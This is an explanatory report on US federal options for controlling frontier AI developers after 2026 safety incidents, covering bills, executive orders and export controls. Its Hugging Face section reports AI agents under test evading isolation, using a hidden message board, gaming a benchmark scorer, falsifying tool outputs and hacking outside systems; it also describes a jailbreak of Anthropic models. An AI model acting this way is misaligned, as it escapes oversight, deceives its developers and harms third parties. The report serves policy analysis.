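# Federal controls on frontier AI developers after a safety incident: the options in the United States

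## The 2026 incidents and who in Washington can act

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of 4 December 2026, the United States had no federal statute on the safety of those models. When a developer reports that one of its systems has caused or nearly caused serious harm, the government can investigate the company, demand information, test its next model, try to take a model out of use, or leave the matter to the company. Most of these options depend either on laws Congress wrote for other purposes or on the company's consent, and a few have only been proposed in bills.

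The debate over which federal controls to use intensified in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on its own.) Legislators from both parties proposed bills, particularly after the breach, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

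### Terms

The leading bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer must also have had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. An earlier draft, from June 2026, used revenue alone, with a threshold of $500 million a year for large developers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The newer test would catch a company that spends billions on training before it sells much, which the older test could have missed. The bill gives the Commerce Department authority to raise the thresholds by regulation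 but not to lower them, so a developer that learned to train equally capable models with less computing power might no longer be covered.

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, acts outside its authorised scope, or escapes its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower category, the "critical safety incident", which covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), loss of control of the model, harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The threshold for catastrophe is a single incident in which the model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

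Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including in tests and research, before or without public release. In the FRONTIER Act, however, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to third parties, and access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so a model that a company runs only in its own laboratory is not deployed under the bill. Other parts of the bill do cover internal use. A large developer would have to publish how it decides whether to use a model internally, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict such use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

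Federal measures also differ in how firmly they bind. A voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company keeps to it. One example is the accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described as largely voluntary steps such as internal and external audits. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it binds a private company only where a statute allows that. An agency action is a step that a department takes under powers it already has, such as a licence requirement or a lawsuit. Only a statute, which is a law passed by Congress, can give an agency new powers. Very little federal activity on AI has led to a statute. In its selection of AI legislation, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026)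 listed only one enacted law at the start of August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which concerns intimate images published without consent.

### The Hugging Face breach

In May and June 2026, two months before the break-in, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had closed off many of the training environments from the internet and from one another, but the agents got round both restrictions and used an internal software server as a message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the server out, and the staff who dealt with the outage did not understand what the message board meant. They rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the board, and testing resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before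 Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had by then missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

The tests were cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. One evaluation, ExploitGym, contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Agents stuck on those tasks rarely gave up. By 8 July they had a new message board and were looking for help outside the company. On 9 July one agent got into a customer's application running on Modal, a cloud computing platform. By the next day the agents had turned to Hugging Face.

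From 11 to 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion.

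Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible. Its agents were at that point moving through the company's own research network, and they eventually gained administrator control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation that on 20 July linked the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

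The order of events is a problem for any system that relies on developers to report. OpenAI could not have told the government about the main intrusion for nine days after it began, because the company's leaders did not know about it. But it could have reported the behaviour that one of its teams had seen in May, well before anyone outside the company was harmed.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page one (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,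 reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

The attack grew out of an effort to cheat. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a general way to obtain ExploitGym's answers without solving its tasks. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack, in the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, was to learn how the automatic scorer operated so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. According to OpenAI, however, its version of the scorer did not check how an agent had reached its answer. Many agents continued the intrusion for days after they had the answer they needed, though this did not improve their scores.

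It is less clear how far the agents set out to deceive people. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, but the ones the investigators saw were easily noticed trials, and they found that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. Because the evidence on deception is mixed and nothing in OpenAI's account comes near 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, the breach would most plausibly count as "loss of control" under the FRONTIER Act. The bill's list of definitions does not include that phrase.

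A review before public release might also never have covered the main model involved. OpenAI called it a pre-release model in July, but in August described an internal-only research model. Investigators estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the less capable of the two models OpenAI named in July, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

These findings are fairly trustworthy about the agents' behaviour but less so about the company's. Two METR employees and Greenblatt spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact. But OpenAI defined the period they could examine, and their agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own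 investigation and repairs. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. On the excluded matters, the public has to rely on OpenAI's account, which the company says it checked with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. A regulator would probably want to examine those matters first.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It quarantined the main model's weights, delayed some training runs, and promised to isolate its test environments more strictly and monitor agents' reasoning more closely.

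### Testing failures and product failures

By 6 August, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was speaking on television about AI models' "unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). OpenAI's August account alone describes several separate compromises, all of which arose in training or testing.

Researchers found a way round the safety guardrails of Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models that customers were already using. The bypass could have exposed unrestricted hacking capabilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence for both models, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide for a time, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. Mills reports no attack that used the weakness, so this was a safety incident only in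 the sense of a near miss.

| Dates in 2026 | Developer | What was affected | Who disclosed it | Where it arose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May to early July | OpenAI | Its internal software server, with an outage from 4 July | OpenAI, August | Training and testing |
| June | Anthropic | Guardrails of Mythos and Fable | Researchers; the Commerce Department acted on 12 June | Products in use |
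| 9 July | OpenAI | A customer's application on Modal | OpenAI, August | Testing |
| 10–13 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's servers, credentials and some private data | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | Testing |
| 13–19 July | OpenAI | Its own research network and a research cluster | OpenAI, August | Testing |

The difference in the last column determines which federal tools are useful. In June, Commerce had a product to restrict, and customers noticed when they lost access to it. In July, the main model had no customers, so there was no release to block, and an official who wanted to intervene would have needed authority over what a company does in its own laboratory.

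### Who can act

No single federal body is in charge of frontier AI safety. The White House can direct the agencies by executive order and can bargain with the companies. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 did some of each. It set up a voluntary framework for government assessment of frontier models and, as Mills notes, stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by two members of Congress, gives the length of the voluntary review as 30 days.

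The Commerce Department has two relevant arms. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models with developers' agreement, and already does so with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Congress has not yet established the centre in law. Doing so was one aim of the June draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The department's export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals in the United States. The June letter to Anthropic relied on that power.

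The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, helps design classified tests of models' hacking ability under the June order, but the order does not let it require access to a model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, can warn companies about weaknesses and help coordinate repairs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition regulator, can demand documents from a company and sue it over unfair or deceptive practices, which may include breaking a public promise about safety.

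Congress can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and pass statutes. The majority party largely controls hearings and subpoenas, and the Democrats won both houses in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a margin of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to look into the causes of AI failures as they happen, but a caucus is an informal group and cannot compel a company to answer its questions.

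A new statute also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump said on 14 September that existing authorities already gave the government adequate tools. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took this as a sign that he would not sign new rules. Lieu drew the opposite lesson from the Anthropic case, arguing that Washington had to improvise with a trade rule that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. That slightly overstates the rule's limits, since two weeks later Commerce exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies from the restriction on Mythos. His complaint about improvisation is stronger. LawAI called the June decision a de facto licensing regime and also concluded that Congress urgently needed to legislate.

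### The bills

The most prominent bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to the legislative record in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring date the bill to June instead.

The confusion probably comes from the Great American AI Act, which the same two members released on 4 June. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft for public comment, and it had not been formally introduced. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists separate titles in the 269-page draft on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The FRONTIER Act turned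 one part of the draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill therefore did not originate with the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI had admitted responsibility only two days before. One of its sponsors, Representative Erin Houchin, did cite the breach as a reason to pass it, in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

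The bill may still change. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. On 18 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which concerns NSA review of models.

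By mid-September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban "superintelligence", meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, but it had not been formally introduced, according to WLRN. Crowell & Moring report that it was introduced in both houses later that month.

The most consequential talks in the Senate, over new powers for the commerce secretary, produced no bill before the election. They involved John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. But they left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

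Unusually, Anthropic has proposed regulation that would apply to itself. In June it called for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and regular risk reports (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*), with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue (Quartz, 2026).

None of these proposals had become law by 4 December, when AP found no clear consensus on which core ideas might be in a final text. The bills already in Congress lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

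| Proposal | Sponsors or authors | Date in 2026 | Status on 4 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Introduced 23 July | Not enacted; Trahan reportedly reworking the text |
| American AI Security Act | Reps. Gottheimer (D) and Lawler (R) | Introduced 18 September | Not enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Introduced 23 July | Not enacted; Lieu plans to press on in the new Congress |
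| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders (I) and Rep. Casar (D) | Announced 3 September, introduced later that month | Not enacted |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) | Under negotiation in September | Not enacted; no package advanced before the election |
| Anthropic's proposal | Anthropic | Published in June | A company's proposal, not law |

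## What a president can require by executive order

With none of those bills in force, a president's quickest option after a safety incident is an executive order, which he can sign the same day without asking Congress. But the June 2026 order on frontier models assigns tasks only to federal bodies, such as the Committee on National Security Systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. To require anything of a company, an agency has to use a power that Congress has given it or a contract that the company has signed.

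The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Later courts have mostly followed the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when he defies its will. Where Congress has been silent, which Jackson called a "zone of twilight", the result depends on the circumstances. Truman lost partly because Congress had decided in 1947 against giving presidents the power to seize plants.

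If a president ordered OpenAI to stop training a model and cited no statute, the order would fall at best in the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power and the president's authority is uncertain. Congress has not rejected a power to halt training, and courts usually read little into bills that failed to pass. A new statute could weaken the president's position. If Congress allowed officials to halt a model only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, a president who halted one for a lesser reason would be overriding a limit that Congress had chosen.

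### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is meant to ensure that the country can produce what it needs for its defence. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from "any person", by regulation, subpoena or other means, when he needs it to administer the Act. He can require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. The government can ask a federal court to enforce a demand, and wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer from refusing, but the court order and the threat of prison might.

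A subpoena under section 705 of the Defense Production Act is probably the best existing tool for finding out what happened in an incident. Officials could send one within days, once they had defined its scope and confirmed that no agency already held adequate data. It would cover a model that the company used only internally, because section 705 applies whether or not a product is on sale.

If a court objected to the demand, it would most likely be over its purpose. The demand has to serve the Act, so officials would need to connect it to national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. That connection would be easier to make after a hacking incident than after a chatbot had harmed its users. Most of the Act's powers also expire after a fixed term unless Congress renews them.

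The Act's other main powers concern supply. The president can make a company accept defence contracts and fill them before its other orders. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. After a safety incident, however, the government may want a developer to withhold a model rather than supply it. A president could try to keep computing chips away from a training run by using the Act's power to allocate materials, but the Act forbids using that power to control the general civilian market unless the material is scarce and essential to defence.

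### Order 14110 and its revocation

President Biden began to test section 705 with Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, very large models. The interim threshold was training that used more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. No publicly known general-purpose model had exceeded the higher threshold at the time.

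Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the test results had to cover biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Separately, anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The interim threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre with fast internal networking.

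The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had used the Act to compel these reports. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to secure defence supplies, and that Biden was using it to supervise a commercial industry. They could also point to the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of great economic and political importance. Commerce had usually used section 705 to survey an industry's capacity, and another objection was that a standing duty to report goes beyond such a survey.

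On the other hand, "any person" is broad language, and collecting information is a modest step compared with licensing or banning a product. Commerce has run compulsory surveys of the semiconductor industry, and companies can answer them without stopping production.

 

A court might well have upheld the demand for information, at least for models with military or hacking uses, but no court ruled on it before the order ended.

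Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Order 14179 directed officials to find and undo actions taken under the revoked order and to write a new AI plan within 180 days (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump called his predecessor's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

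The reporting duty lasted about a year. A finished rule would have been somewhat harder to remove because Commerce would have had to repeal it separately, but a determined administration could still have done so. The 10^26 figure reappears in the FRONTIER Act.

The order would have been somewhat useful in 2026. If OpenAI's internal research model was above the threshold, the company would have had to report its training, security and test results, even though it never planned to release the model. But the order did not separately require companies to report incidents promptly, so officials might have known that OpenAI was running hacking tests without learning that the agents had built a message board.

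### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. Once the president declares a national emergency, he can block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and require records of those transactions. His orders can take effect immediately.

The Act applies only to emergencies involving a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, so it is poorly suited to an accident in an American laboratory. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. The Act would be much better suited to the theft of a model's weights by a foreign intelligence service. Biden used it against foreign threats in Order 14110, when he directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers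 who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, holding by six votes to three that a power to "regulate" imports did not allow the president to impose tariffs. The ruling left in place the powers to block and prohibit transactions, which the Act names expressly. But it weakens any argument that the same list of verbs gives the president a general power over AI training.

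A developer could also invoke the Act's exemption for "information or informational materials", which federal judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are information, and perhaps that model weights are too. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models avoided these problems because it was based on export-control law.

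### Purchasing power and the Anthropic designations

The government can also attach conditions to its contracts. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the president set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency. In 1979 a federal appeals court allowed President Carter to use it to hold contractors to wage and price standards. Several courts later blocked President Biden's requirement that contractors' staff be vaccinated against Covid-19, because they found its link to purchasing too weak.

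By that reasoning, a president could probably require a developer to report security failures in models that agencies use. A condition covering every experiment in the company's laboratory would be harder to defend. Either requirement would bind only companies that wanted federal business, and agencies would need time to write it into contracts.

The Pentagon used the same leverage more harshly in its dispute with Anthropic, though no safety incident prompted the dispute. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" of the models.

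On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth used social media to announce measures against Anthropic that went well beyond cancelling a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the measures required every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

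The Pentagon relied on two supply-chain risk statutes, which Anthropic challenged in different courts. Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had exceeded section 3252, retaliated against the company for its speech, and denied it notice and a hearing. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that the justification rested on a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote after two of the three challenged actions. In it, Michael assumed that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery, a claim the government later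 dropped. Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers argument, the one closest to *Youngstown*. A company fighting an order may therefore do better to challenge how an agency carried it out than to argue that it violates the separation of powers.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the opposite way on the 2018 Act, by two votes to one. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", limited the Act to hostile or deceptive conduct.

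The courts' readings of the two statutes are compatible because the wording differs, but their accounts of the government's motive conflict. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court attributed the ban to failed contract talks and noted that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon, arguing that a military that depends on an AI model cannot easily plan if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

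The ban under the 2018 Act remains in force, so contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from buying it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that such requests rarely succeed but gives this one better odds than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

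Exclusion would be a fast response to a safety incident. Hegseth made his formal finding four days after the announcement, and the Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove the products. On the majority's reading, the government could presumably exclude any developer that trains restrictions into its models, including OpenAI. But exclusion does not stop a company from training a model or selling it to everyone else. The appeals court observed that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban. Exclusion could also discourage developers from keeping limits on their models, since in this case the government penalised a company for doing so.

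### Order 14434 and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump signed his most recent AI order, Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September 2026. It directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) finds that it contains no obligation on private parties and no penalty. For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The order is separate from the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that six technology companies signed the same day.

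Even requiring companies to use the term "super intelligence" is hard. In November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would make the term mandatory. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

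The order's request for a new statutory definition could matter later. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to send him draft language and say whether it should replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence. There appears to have been no public report of its delivery by 4 December, but the adviser may still have met the deadline, because the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public. Only Congress could adopt the definition, and a broader or narrower one would change which products fall under every law that uses it.

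On 4 October Trump also announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His deputies include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Its members can use their own agencies' powers, but creating a task force does not give it any authority over companies.

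The Super Intelligence Force's main product will be a report, due within 120 days. If counted from the announcement, the deadline falls at the start of February 2027, a month into the new Congress. The charter asks whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The report is also meant to cover standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation might do.

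Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion, and has pointed to the risk models that banks and securities firms worked out with their regulators. But financial regulators have statutory powers to inspect and punish firms, and no agency has equivalent powers over frontier developers. Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, complained that the task force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

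## Suspending a released model through export controls

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the Commerce Department's restriction on two Anthropic models in June 2026 as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Commerce required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone, although Commerce had not ordered a shutdown.

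### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use its models to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public. Small AI systems called classifiers check each exchange with Fable 5 and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin of safety.

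That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading developers' models.

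On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Commerce set a 90-minute deadline and that the company had received no earlier sign that officials saw the model as a security threat. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". Both accounts may be true, since Anthropic was arguing in those hours that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things without a jailbreak.

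Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

The government already had doubts about Anthropic. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. This history may explain why Lutnick's letter covered Mythos 5 even though Amazon's jailbreak concerned Fable 5.

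Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch, and a person close to the company said officials had approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. If so, the government withdrew its approval after three days.

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted named organisations from the controls on Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

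### The "is informed" letter and the deemed export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute on exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally the bureau publishes a rule listing an item, and exporters check whether they need a licence to send it to a particular country.

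The bureau can act more quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a named export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public comment, though a public rule often follows. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Unlike those letters, the June letter covered an online service and applied to every foreigner in the world.

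Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the 2018 Act and provides for interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

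The regulations also treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If an American company shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its San Francisco office, the law "deems" that an export to India. The rule covers foreign nationals who are not lawful permanent residents, including those who live in the United States and those from friendly countries.

Lutnick applied this idea as widely as he could. Anthropic needed a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because Anthropic also needed a licence to serve a French student in Boston. It probably needed one to serve an American tourist in Paris too, since the letter covered destinations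 as well as people. Most corporate customers employ some foreign nationals, so Anthropic could not safely have kept the service running for American companies either.

Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Under the Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The government can impose civil penalties without proving intent. Anthropic's service reached hundreds of millions of people and the rule took effect immediately, so shutting down was the only safe way to comply. A company that had already checked its customers' citizenship might have kept part of its service running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers to consider whether they now need such checks.

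### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so users receive its answers over the internet but never the model itself. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Lawfare, 2026), Rozenshtein argues that the strength of the government's case depends on whether it claims to control the model's weights, its answers, or any use of it.

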